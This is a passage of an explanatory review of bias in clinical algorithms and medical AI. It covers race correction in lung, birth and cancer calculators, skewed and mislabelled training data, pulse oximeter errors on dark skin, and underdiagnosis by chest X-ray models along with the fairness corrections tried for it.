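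The same correction protected some Black workers. In 1978 US workplace regulators required a race-specific factor in cotton workers' lung tests so that employers would not turn away Black applicants for having "poor" lungs. A single equation for everyone detects more disease in Black patients, but it may also disqualify more Black applicants from firefighting or commercial driving. It could also prevent some Black patients from having lung cancer surgery, because surgeons use lung function to decide who is fit for an operation. White patients' expected values fall under the new equation, so some could lose a diagnosis.

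The American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society now recommend one race-averaged equation, GLI-Global. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that averaging still involves an assumption about why lung volumes differ. They calculated that GLI-Global attributes 62% of the Black–White gap to social and environmental harm. Earlier research by Adibi and others estimated the share in US adults at 26.3%. If that estimate is right, the new equation will label some healthy Black people as impaired. But the estimate included only exposures recorded in a national survey, so the true share may be higher.

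Outcome data support the change well. Studies in US populations found that people who exhale the same volume of air have about the same risk of death whatever their race, which suggests that the race-specific score obscured risk. Comparisons of predictive accuracy are less helpful. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested a deliberately absurd reference that gives everyone the same expected volume, regardless of age, sex or height. Among people with or at risk of lung disease, those who died within ten years scored lower than those who survived in 79% of comparisons, against 64% for GLI-Global and 60% for the race-specific equation. Lung volume shrinks with age, so the absurd score was probably reflecting age.

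### Birth after a caesarean

The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean (VBAC) estimates a woman's chance of delivering vaginally if she attempts labour after an earlier caesarean. The original version gave Black and Hispanic women a lower chance than White women with the same medical history. Its designers had found lower success rates in those groups. They had also found that marital status and insurance type predicted success but left both out of the formula, which suggests that they regarded race, unlike the other two, as biological.

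The outcome also depended partly on care, since obstetricians decide when to end a labour and operate. A low estimate could then discourage a woman from trying labour and keep the recorded rates low. A revised calculator without race or ethnicity replaced the original in 2021. It gives Black and Hispanic women higher estimates than before, so fewer of them should hear that labour isn't worth attempting. But if their success rates remain lower, for whatever reason, some will attempt labour based on an estimate that is too high and end up with an unplanned caesarean, which is riskier than a planned one.

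### When leaving race out does harm

Two medical societies have refused to remove race from their calculators, one for thoracic surgery and one for fractures caused by osteoporosis. Both argued that removing it would make the calculators less accurate, which would be unfair to the groups that reformers want to protect.

Colorectal cancer is the best-documented example of how this can happen. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A family history of the disease normally indicates higher risk. Only 5.9% of Black participants reported one, compared with 8.4% of White participants, even though the Black participants had slightly more cancer. Black participants were also more likely to say they did not know their family history. A reported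 family history raised the odds of cancer within ten years by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, probably because so many of those with affected relatives were in the "no history" group.

A model without race has to give family history the same weight for Black and White participants, and in the one Zink and colleagues built, a family history raised everyone's odds by 26%. That model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants'. When they added race and let the weight of family history differ between the groups, the Black share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. If doctors used such a score to decide whom to screen, leaving race out would direct some screening away from Black patients. Race here is a proxy for a difference in data quality, and using it requires no assumption about biology. Zink and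 colleagues also cite earlier work that found racial bias in models of colorectal cancer recurrence that omitted race.

The gain was modest, however. Among Black participants, the model's ability to rank people by risk improved only from 0.608 to 0.611, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gotkine (2024), in *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions*, reports that Madison Coots and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, where including race brought less clinical benefit than expected. A better estimate helps only if it changes a decision, and the decisions most likely to change are close calls, where treating and not treating are about equally good.

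Many patients are less troubled by race in formulas than the reformers are. Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity as an input, but only 47% with a postal code, a common substitute. For lung tests, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the race-averaged one. In another survey, of 66 US lung specialists, 9% preferred the race-specific equations and 64% the race-averaged one. The public's preferences count against the assumption that replacing race with a measure of neighbourhood poverty will earn patients' trust, though they can't settle which formula is more accurate.

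The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS, 2023) concluded that including race can help, harm or make no difference, depending on the algorithm, and therefore recommends deciding case by case. The evidence from kidneys, lungs and colorectal cancer favors this approach over a general ban, although it is slower.

### What remains after race is deleted

In November 2026, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* described a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. However, a study cited by the trade magazine For The Record found that only seven of 48 calculators using race had been revised. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that even the 2021 kidney equation has been adopted unevenly. CHCF, a California health foundation, says such tools persist partly because responsibility is divided among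 clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers.

Old results also stay in the records that developers use to train AI. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) identify four ways race correction enters a model: inputs that are already race-corrected, race as an explicit input, other variables from which the model can infer race, and separate models for each race. They argue that the obvious fix for each fails, often because of what remains in the data.

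A developer might train a model on records from before 2021 to predict which patients should see a kidney specialist. If the developer deleted the race column, Black patients' eGFR results would still be 15.9% higher than those of White patients with the same blood test results. The developer could recalculate them from the stored creatinine levels. But if the label is whether a doctor referred the patient, the model will still learn from decisions that doctors made using the inflated numbers, and it may rate Black patients as less in need of a specialist. The model might also infer race from other variables, as some image models can from chest X-rays. Language models can pick up the old formulas from medical text.

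Changing the equation can also disrupt a model already in use. When a laboratory switches, the 50-year-old Black man's result drops from 20.9 to 19.2 and the White man's rises from 18.0 to 19.2, though neither man's kidneys have changed. A model that tracks decline could misclassify the drop as worsening disease and the rise as recovery, unless its developer recalculates the earlier results with the new equation.

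## Patients missing from the data, or measured and diagnosed less well

A model can be wrong about a group of patients because of its data, even when no formula mentions race. The group may be scarce in the data, its patients may get less accurate measurements, or doctors may miss its illnesses more often. These problems need different remedies, though people often call them all "unrepresentative data". Recruiting more patients helps when the group is scarce, but not when an instrument misreads dark skin or doctors leave a disease undiagnosed.

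### Where the patients come from

A few countries supply most of the data. Health Imaging's *Lack of diverse datasets in AI research puts patients at risk* describes a review of 7,314 AI studies, in which 40.8% of datasets came from the United States and 13.7% from China. The American data was also concentrated in a few states. Stanford HAI's *The Geographic Bias in Medical AI Tools* (2020) describes how three Stanford researchers reviewed five years of papers on diagnostic algorithms. Among the US studies whose patients they could locate, 71% used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and about 60% used patients only from those states. Thirty-four states contributed no patients. The researchers did not show that this had harmed anyone. One of them, Amit Kaushal, pointed out that this concentration also limits which problems developers can study, so a condition common only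 in other states may never get a tool.

*Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a 2025 review of 390 studies of clinical models, found that about 32% of the models came from mainland China, Taiwan or Hong Kong, 22% from the European Union and 18% from the United States. India and Pakistan, which have about a fifth of the world's people, together produced 2%.

The newest survey, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026), covers 171 studies of tools that clinicians already use, with 209,772 patients. Of the patient cohorts whose location was known, 29% came from China and 19% from the United States. High-income and upper-middle-income countries together supplied 95.1%, lower-middle-income countries 4.9%, and low-income countries none. The survey counts the patients on whom researchers evaluated the tools, not those in the training data, and its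 search ended in January 2024.

Men outnumbered women less consistently than the usual account suggests. Only 83 of the 171 studies reported sex. In 53 of those 83, there were fewer than about seven patients of one sex for every ten of the other. Men were the majority in 26 of these 53 studies and women in 27. Some of the imbalance was probably appropriate, since the survey included tools for breast cancer.

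Genetic data represent the world's population less well than any of these. Barbosa da Silva and colleagues cite an estimate that people of European descent make up 80% of participants in genome-wide association studies, which look for gene variants linked to disease, but 16% of the world's population. Developers use the results of these studies to build genetic risk scores for conditions such as cancer and heart disease. The scores are most accurate for people of European descent and can be uninformative or misleading for people of African, Asian or Indigenous ancestry.

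Pooling public datasets adds less variety than one might expect. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, published in August 2026, catalogued 45 collections of abdominal scans with 47,049 studies in total and found that half of the studies were reused from earlier collections. A developer who combines several collections may therefore train on the same patients twice. About three-quarters of the collections came from North America and Europe, and none came from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia.

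People outside the company often cannot check who was in the data. In the 2025 review, 84% of studies gave no ethnic breakdown and 31% did not report sex. American studies did better, but 44% still omitted ethnicity. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Only 43.5% of the summaries reported patients' sex, and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. For commercial radiology products, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* found 545 validation studies, of which 77 gave both the number of patients in a subgroup and the product's results for that subgroup.

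### Why the majority comes first

Because training minimises total error, a small group has little influence on the result. Suppose the data include 1,000 patients with a certain symptom, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. Patients with the symptom have a 20% risk of disease in group A and a 40% risk in group B. A model that cannot tell the groups apart will predict the overall rate of 22% for everyone ((180 + 40)/1,000). That is 2 percentage points too high for group A and 18 points too low for group B.

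Equal numbers alone would not solve this. With 500 patients from each group, the model would estimate a 30% risk for everyone and be 10 points off in each case. To do better, it needs information that separates the groups, such as another symptom, a laboratory result or recorded race, and enough patients from group B to estimate their risk. When that information is available, more data from a scarce group clearly helps. An estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way with 100 patients, but about 3 points with 1,000.

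The effect of scarce data on accuracy varies in practice. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, tools were right 82.9% of the time in the country or city where they were developed, compared with 77.3% for clinicians. Elsewhere, the tools were right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. A drop like this in the tools' accuracy is expected when patients or equipment differ from those in the training data, which is called distribution shift. But the studies covered different diseases, so some of the drop may be due to harder cases.

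The evidence by race is weaker. The tools were right 82.0% of the time for White and Asian patients and 79.7% for Black and multiracial patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. When a study did not report race, the survey inferred it from the patients' country, so its racial categories are crude.

Some models trained on one group work well on others. *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence* describes a neural network that Noseworthy and colleagues built to detect hearts that pump too weakly. They trained it on a non-Hispanic White cohort, yet it performed consistently across racial and ethnic groups in a separate set of patients. A model can learn from one group and work on others if the disease produces the same signal in all of them. A lopsided dataset is a reason to test a model on the missing groups, but it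 doesn't prove that the model will work poorly for them. Image models for skin disease and chest X-rays have had more trouble working across groups.

### How skin pigment affects an oxygen reading

A pulse oximeter estimates the percentage of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen. It clips onto a finger and shines two kinds of light through it, red at about 660 nanometres and infrared at about 940. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, and less infrared. Arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the device separates the part of the signal that pulses from the part that stays steady. It then calculates

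R = (pulsing red / steady red) ÷ (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

and converts R into a percentage, using a curve that the manufacturer fitted to volunteers whose blood oxygen it had measured directly. A higher R means less oxygen.

Because skin does not pulse, dividing by the steady signal would cancel out its colour if each lamp emitted a single wavelength. But ordinary oximeters use light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which emit a band of wavelengths, and the skin pigment melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. The red light that reaches the blood therefore has a slightly longer average wavelength than the device is designed for. Oxygen-poor blood absorbs less of this light, so R comes out too low and the oxygen reading too high.

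*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) links the bias to this spread of wavelengths and proposes single-wavelength light sources as a remedy. Two experiments support their argument. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that pigment made the absorption of red light in live pigs less sensitive to changes in oxygen. The pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* compared an LED device and a laser prototype in people. Lasers emit a much narrower band of wavelengths than LEDs. As oxygen fell, the LED device read progressively higher in people with dark skin than in people with light skin, while the laser device showed almost no difference between the two groups. The laser device is still experimental, and the FDA has not approved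 it for clinical use.

### How often oximeters miss low oxygen

Sjoding and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2020 by comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood samples. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, reports their main finding that, among patients with a reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients. The study used recorded race, which is a poor guide to skin tone.

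In a later English study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone directly. They enrolled 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, deliberately including many with dark skin, and measured the colour of each patient's hand with a handheld instrument. They then tested five fingertip oximeters that the National Health Service had given people to use at home during the COVID-19 pandemic, and compared 11,018 readings with blood samples taken at the same time.

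On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with dark skin than in those with light skin. The effect on missed cases was much larger. Under the home scheme, people were to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less and go to an emergency department at 92% or less. When true saturation was 92% or lower, some readings were still above 94%, too high for the patient to be instructed to seek help. Depending on the device, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings from light-skinned patients and 7.6% to 62.2% of those from dark-skinned patients.

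A small average error can have this effect because many sick patients have saturations close to the cutoff. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and readings scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of readings will be above 94%. If the device also adds 1.5 points to every reading, the share rises to 40%.

By contrast, false alarms, meaning low readings when oxygen was adequate, became rarer as skin got darker. The choice of device also mattered so much that a dark-skinned patient using the device that worked best on dark skin was less likely to get a falsely reassuring reading than a light-skinned patient using the worst one. The study tested cheap home devices on critically ill people, not the hospital monitors that staff used for treatment decisions, so its percentages may not apply to those monitors.

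### US guidance on oximeters

The FDA has proposed stricter tests for new oximeters, but its guidance was still a draft in autumn 2026. *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends that manufacturers test each device on at least 150 healthy adults while lowering their blood oxygen in a laboratory. The volunteers should fall into three bands of skin tone, with at least a quarter in each. The average error should differ between the bands by less than 1.5 percentage points when true saturation is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. An advisory panel told the agency in 2022 that factors other than pigment, such as poor circulation, also explained part of the disparity.

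These limits may be too loose. The average gaps in the English study were mostly within 1.5 points, but every device missed low oxygen at least twice as often in dark-skinned patients. The results are not strictly comparable, because the proposed standard uses healthy volunteers and the study used intensive care patients. Still, a device could plausibly meet the standard and miss low oxygen much more often in dark-skinned patients.

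The guidance would not bind manufacturers even if finalised. The FDA listed an oximeter document in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. A year later, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising the guidance was on the agency's second-tier list for fiscal 2027, of documents it will publish if resources permit.

### From the oximeter into the model

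Many risk models use oxygen readings, and Barbosa da Silva and colleagues warn that these models can spread the oximeter's error more widely. They add that the problem may be worse in Latin America and the Caribbean, where health systems import most of their devices and do not calibrate them locally. The error affects a model differently depending on whether the reading is an input or the label.

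Suppose the reading is an input to a model that predicts death within a week. Two patients have a true saturation of 91%, but the oximeter shows 91% for the light-skinned patient and 93% for the dark-skinned one. If most of the training data came from light-skinned patients, the model has learned that 93% is fairly safe, and it gives the second patient a lower risk. The label is sound because hospitals record deaths reliably, so a model with enough data could learn that a reading of 93% means a higher risk for dark-skinned patients. But it would need their skin tone as an input, which hospital records rarely contain, and recorded race is a rough substitute.

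The problem is harder to correct when the reading is the label the model is trained to predict. For example, a model might predict which patients' oxygen will drop below 90%, as measured by the oximeter. If the device misses more of those drops in dark-skinned patients, the model will underestimate how often their oxygen falls that low. A falsely high reading can also make a doctor less likely to take the blood sample that would show the true level. More readings from the same devices would only make the model's estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Better oximeters would fix future data, but old readings would need to be corrected or replaced.

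### Tests that doctors do not order

Developers commonly treat untested patients as if they had tested negative, so a group that gets fewer tests can look healthier than it is, as with sepsis.

Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, measured how unequal testing is in the emergency departments of two US teaching hospitals, Michigan Medicine in Ann Arbor and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The Boston hospital supplies one of the datasets that developers use most. The researchers began with about 878,000 visits by Black and White adults. Where possible, they paired each Black patient's visit with a visit to the same hospital by a White patient of the same age and sex, with the same main complaint and triage score (the urgency rating a nurse gives on arrival). This left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Michigan.

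The table shows how much more often White patients got each test than Black patients after matching, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means Black patients got the test more often.

| Test | Boston | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 (1.1 to 2.4) | 2.0 (1.6 to 2.5) |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Blood culture | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.2) | 0.7 (0.4 to 1.1) |
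| Troponin | −2.1 (−2.6 to −1.6) | −2.2 (−2.7 to −1.8) |

Matching removed most of the raw difference. Before matching, the gap in blood count testing in Boston was 9.1 points, largely because White patients were older and arrived with more urgent problems. The triage score used in matching could itself be biased, but leaving it out gave similar results. Three other tests showed no significant difference at both hospitals.

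The blood culture result is the most relevant to AI, because the second Epic sepsis model is trained on a definition of sepsis that requires a culture. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, so Black patients were about 8% less likely to have one. If the missing cultures would have been positive as often as those taken, the records would understate serious infection in Black patients by about 8%. The true effect is probably smaller, because doctors tend to skip tests for patients who seem least likely to be ill.

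The pattern was reversed for troponin, a marker of damage to the heart muscle, so a model that learned about heart attacks from these records could underestimate the risk for White patients. Chang and colleagues also could not tell which tests were necessary. If doctors were ordering unnecessary blood counts for White patients, the extra tests would find little disease and hardly change the labels.

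### Filling in the missing diagnoses

One remedy, training only on patients who had the test, throws away most of the data, and the resulting model may not work for untested patients, who are usually less ill.

A companion paper from the same research group, *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024), treats the untested patients' diagnoses as unknown. It uses a standard statistical method called expectation-maximization. The algorithm first estimates how likely each untested patient is to have been ill, given recorded features such as vital signs and race. It then refits the prediction model to those estimates and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

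TechTarget's *Medical testing inequities contribute to racial bias in AI* describes how the researchers tested the correction on simulated data. They took patients they knew were ill and relabelled some as untested and healthy. A model trained on the altered data performed markedly worse. With the correction, it could tell patients with sepsis from those without about 60% of the time, close to the result with unaltered data.

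This shows that the method can undo a bias that researchers introduced themselves. Correcting bias in real hospital data is harder because doctors often order a test when a patient looks unwell in a way that nobody writes down. The tested patients are then sicker than untested patients with the same vital signs, so a method that learns from the tested patients could overestimate illness among the rest. Even the corrected model was a weak predictor, so a hospital would have little reason to use it as it stands.

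### Checking a model against incomplete records

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 who are sick. Doctors diagnose 80 of the sick people in group A and 50 in group B. (These gaps are invented, and much larger than the differences in testing that Chang and colleagues found.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sick | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 80 | 50 |
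| Model's average risk | 8% | 5% |
| Rate in the records | 8% | 5% |
| True rate | 10% | 10% |

A model that fits the records well will give average risks of 8% in group A and 5% in group B. An auditor who checks it against the same records will find the 80 cases in group A and 50 in group B that it predicts. The model is perfectly calibrated to the label in both groups, yet it understates the true risk by a fifth in group A and by half in group B. Testing the model on held-back records, as developers normally do, does not reveal the error, because the same doctors made the diagnoses in both the training and test records.

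Such a check can even make the worse of two models look better. Suppose model 1 flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in each group and nobody else. Its sensitivity according to the records is 80% in both groups, but it finds only 64 of the 100 sick people in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B. Model 2 flags 80 of the 100 sick people in each group, whether or not a doctor diagnosed them, and no healthy people. Model 2 is clearly better and treats the groups equally, but the undiagnosed patients it flags, 16 in group A and 40 in group B, look like false alarms when checked against the records. It therefore appears to be correct for 80% of the people it flags in group A and only 50% in group B. An auditor who trusted the records would prefer model 1, or would adjust model 2 to flag fewer people in group B.

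### When more data helps

Adding records helps when a group has too few patients in the data but those patients are measured and diagnosed accurately. Often a group is both underrepresented and measured or diagnosed less well, because people who rarely appear in research data may also have less access to doctors. Suppose a developer has 100 patients from group B, all from a hospital that diagnoses 80% of sick people, and adds 900 more from clinics that diagnose 50%. If 10% of patients are sick at both the hospital and the clinics, the group's recorded rate of illness drops from 8% to 5.3%. The data now include ten times as many patients from group B, but the model underestimates their risk by more than before.

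A modest amount of independent data can reveal missed diagnoses and measurement errors that a large volume of routine records cannot. In a larger population with the same rates as the two groups in the table, a health system could test 1,000 randomly chosen people without a diagnosis from each group, whether or not a doctor suspected illness. It would expect to find about 22 sick people in group A and 53 in group B, which would expose the gap. This is feasible for a blood test but not for a risky or expensive procedure, where researchers have to rely on later outcomes such as deaths. Oximeters also needed an independent check, and the English study could measure their error with 903 patients because it had blood samples to compare with the readings.

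## Why image models miss disease more often in some groups

Scarce data and missed diagnoses affect image models as they affect other medical AI. An image can also contain traces of the patient's age, sex or race, or of the camera and hospital that produced it, and a model's diagnosis can come to depend on them. *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* (Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez, 2025) notes that researchers have found bias in every area of medical image analysis, though most of the literature is about chest X-rays.

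### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained a standard neural network separately on three public collections of chest X-rays, from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They also trained it on all three combined, which made 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Using only the image, the network predicted which of a list of diseases were present and whether there was "no finding", meaning none of them. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of X-rays with a listed disease that the model marked "no finding". If a hospital used such a model for triage, those patients would wait longer to see a doctor.

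In the Boston data, the model underdiagnosed women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) more often than others. Rates were highest among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The Stanford data showed the same pattern for women and younger patients, but did not include race or insurance. The Boston hospital had recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so those comparisons left out about 100,000 X-rays.

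In the NIH collection, the model missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers may partly explain this, and note that the NIH centre admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying. This exception still suggests that the gaps depend on how patients come to a hospital and how their images are labelled, and not only on what disease looks like in a woman's or a young person's chest.

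The ranking also tends to reverse among patients whom the model classified as healthy. In this group, women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people, because disease was less common among them to begin with. A doctor who relied on a "no finding" result would therefore be wrong less often about a young woman than about an old man, even though a young woman who was ill was more likely to get that result than an old man who was ill.

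### Recognising race from a scan

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that image models can identify a patient's recorded race from medical images, which human experts cannot do. The researchers used common types of model on public and private collections that included chest and limb X-rays, lung CT scans and mammograms. The models remained accurate when the researchers altered characteristics such as age, tissue density and physique. Matthew Lungren, one of the team, describes the work in Stanford HAI's *Risks of AI Race Detection in the Medical System* (2021).

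A review, *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* (2022), adds that the models also recognised race in outside data and drew on every region of the image. A developer therefore cannot remove the signal by cropping out one part of the image. The models could recognise race even in images so degraded that experts could not tell they were medical scans.

The result does not hold equally for all kinds of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), models trained on ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions. They predicted race less accurately, and that performance did not carry over well to other institutions. The experiments suggested that the models were inferring race from other characteristics that differed between the groups in the data, and these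 may go with race at one hospital but not at others.

### How a model can use what it encodes

A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines them into a prediction. A model encodes race if a second, simple model can predict the patient's race from those features. Encoding race does no harm by itself, because the last layer may give the features that reveal race no weight when it predicts disease.

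A model risks missing disease more often in one group when group membership predicts the label in the training data, because it can then reduce its errors by using the group as a shortcut. Suppose 100 young and 100 old patients have X-rays that are hard to read, and 30 of the young and 70 of the old are sick. A model that cannot detect age has to treat them all alike, and makes 100 errors whether it labels everyone healthy or everyone sick. A model that detects age can label the young healthy and the old sick, which reduces the errors to 60, but all 30 of the sick people it misses are young.

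Training favours the second model because it makes fewer errors. The same could happen with race or sex wherever recorded rates of disease differ between groups. Radiologists would be unlikely to notice because, as Stanford HAI points out, they often do not know the patient's race when they read a scan.

### Other explanations for the gaps

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with the most missed disease generally had the fewest false alarms. They argue that this pattern fits only selective underdiagnosis, because random noise would raise both kinds of error. The pattern is evidence against noise, but it doesn't rule out an effect of prevalence. In the age example, the model misses disease only in young patients and raises false alarms only in old ones, although every label is correct. The researchers also used one cutoff for all groups, which tends to produce the same pattern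 when disease is less common in one of them. They reply that equal rates of underdiagnosis are desirable even when prevalence differs, because the missed patients are worse off either way. That is a reasonable position on what a model should do, but it doesn't establish what caused the gap.

Label errors could make the measured gap too small or too large. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. The reports can also be wrong. If radiologists overlook more disease in Black patients, the X-rays they misread are labeled "no finding", and a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The true gap would then be wider than the measured one. But if the software more often labeled one group's X-rays with a disease the reports didn't support, a model that correctly classified those patients as healthy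 would appear to underdiagnose them.

Groups may also differ in which diseases they have and how advanced those diseases are. Compared with sick patients in general, the patients the model missed were more likely to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). If one group's illnesses are more often hard to see, a model will miss more of them even if it doesn't use the patient's group.

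### Testing whether encoding goes with unfairness

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Nature Medicine, 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues looked for a link between the two findings. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the training method and settings. Each model predicted one of four labels: no finding, an enlarged heart, a pleural effusion or a collapsed lung. The team considered age, sex, race, and sex and race combined.

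The researchers measured how strongly each disease model encoded a patient's group by freezing the model's features and fitting a simple statistical model to predict the group from them. They measured unfairness by comparing how often the disease model missed illness in two groups, such as patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. The gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points.

Models that encoded a group more strongly also had wider gaps. The correlation (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Shortcuts could explain this pattern, but the correlation does not prove that the models used them, because a training setting could increase both encoding and unfairness without one causing the other.

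### Training corrections and their costs

The team then tried several ways of correcting the models during training. ReSample rebalances the data so that small groups count for more. GroupDRO gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. DANN, an adversarial method, trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the main model's features, and trains the main model to make that prediction fail.

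Ordinary training left a gap of about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults in how often the model missed an enlarged heart. In tests at the hospital that supplied the training data, GroupDRO and DANN produced models that closed this gap with similar overall accuracy, whereas rebalancing the data helped only in some cases.

However, models with smaller gaps in missed disease did worse on other measures. For "no finding", they tended to have larger gaps in calibration between groups, and the two gaps had a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. They also had lower average precision, which falls when a model's positive results are less reliable. The conflict with calibration follows from the impossibility results for groups with different rates of disease. In the age example, a developer could equalise rates of missed disease by making the model ignore age, but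 its estimates would then be too high for the young and too low for the old.

In a pneumonia study reported by AuntMinnieEurope in August 2026, the original model had an AUC of 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women, and women got more false alarms. AUC measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers combined equal sampling of men and women with adversarial training, which reduced the performance gaps and kept the overall AUC at 0.864. But sensitivity improved more in men, so the gap in missed pneumonia grew. Whether the correction was worthwhile depends on whether missed pneumonia does more harm than unnecessary antibiotics and imaging in the hospital using the model.

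A simpler method is augmentation, which alters the training images so that a model cannot depend on incidental details. Stanford HAI warned in 2021 that distorting images might do little to remove bias in medical imaging. But *Drop the shortcuts* (2024) reports that augmentation improved fairness and made race and other demographics harder to detect.

### Why the gains often fail at a new hospital

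Yang and colleagues tested their corrected models on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too, but fairer models were not consistently fairer elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere in five, and the relationship was positive but weak in three more. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for pleural effusion and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

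When a model moves to a new hospital, the gap between two groups' error rates equals the gap at the old hospital plus the difference between the groups' changes in error. One model trained at Stanford to predict "no finding" had almost no gap between women and men there. On the Boston data, the share of sick patients it labeled healthy was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than at Stanford, which left women 3.2 points worse off than men (the figures are rounded). The model had not changed, but the new patients and images made the task harder for women than for men.

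A correction can equalise errors only for the patients, equipment and disease rates in its training data. If 30% of young patients with unclear X-rays are sick at one hospital but half are sick at another, a model that balanced its errors at the first will not do so at the second. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) describes the same problem with international X-ray tools for tuberculosis and silicosis (a lung disease caused by dust) among former miners in southern Africa. It argues that marginalised groups are typically harmed most when patients differ from those in the training data.

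Developers usually have to choose a model before they see data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing across 42 combinations of outside dataset, disease and patient characteristic. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps between groups in the outside data than choosing the model with the smallest gap in the original data. Among the training methods, DANN, which removes that information, did best. These results support the idea that shortcuts cause some of the unfairness, since a shortcut learned at one hospital may be wrong at another.

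The evidence for this advice is weaker for race than for age or sex. Only the Boston and Stanford collections recorded race, so evidence on whether racial fairness carries over between hospitals comes from a single pair. Removing demographic information can also do harm when it is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

### A newer type of model and human radiologists

Labels generated by software may have caused some of the gaps, so a model trained without them might be fairer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. They used CheXzero, a vision-language model that learns by matching X-rays to the text of their reports. It can then answer written questions about diseases for which it had no labelled examples.

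The researchers compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on 666 X-rays from Stanford. Its accuracy matched or exceeded theirs on three conditions, with AUCs from 0.917 to 0.938. But its rates of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' did, especially between White men and Black women. In the larger Boston collection, it underdiagnosed women, Black patients and adults under 40 most often, much as the 2021 models had.

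The test is important because it has a human baseline, but it was small. If it had the same mix of patients as the whole Stanford collection, only about 17 of the 666 X-rays came from Black women, and not all of those showed disease. Radiologists also decided which answers counted as correct. If radiologists share a blind spot for some group, the comparison would miss it and make radiologists look fairer than they are.

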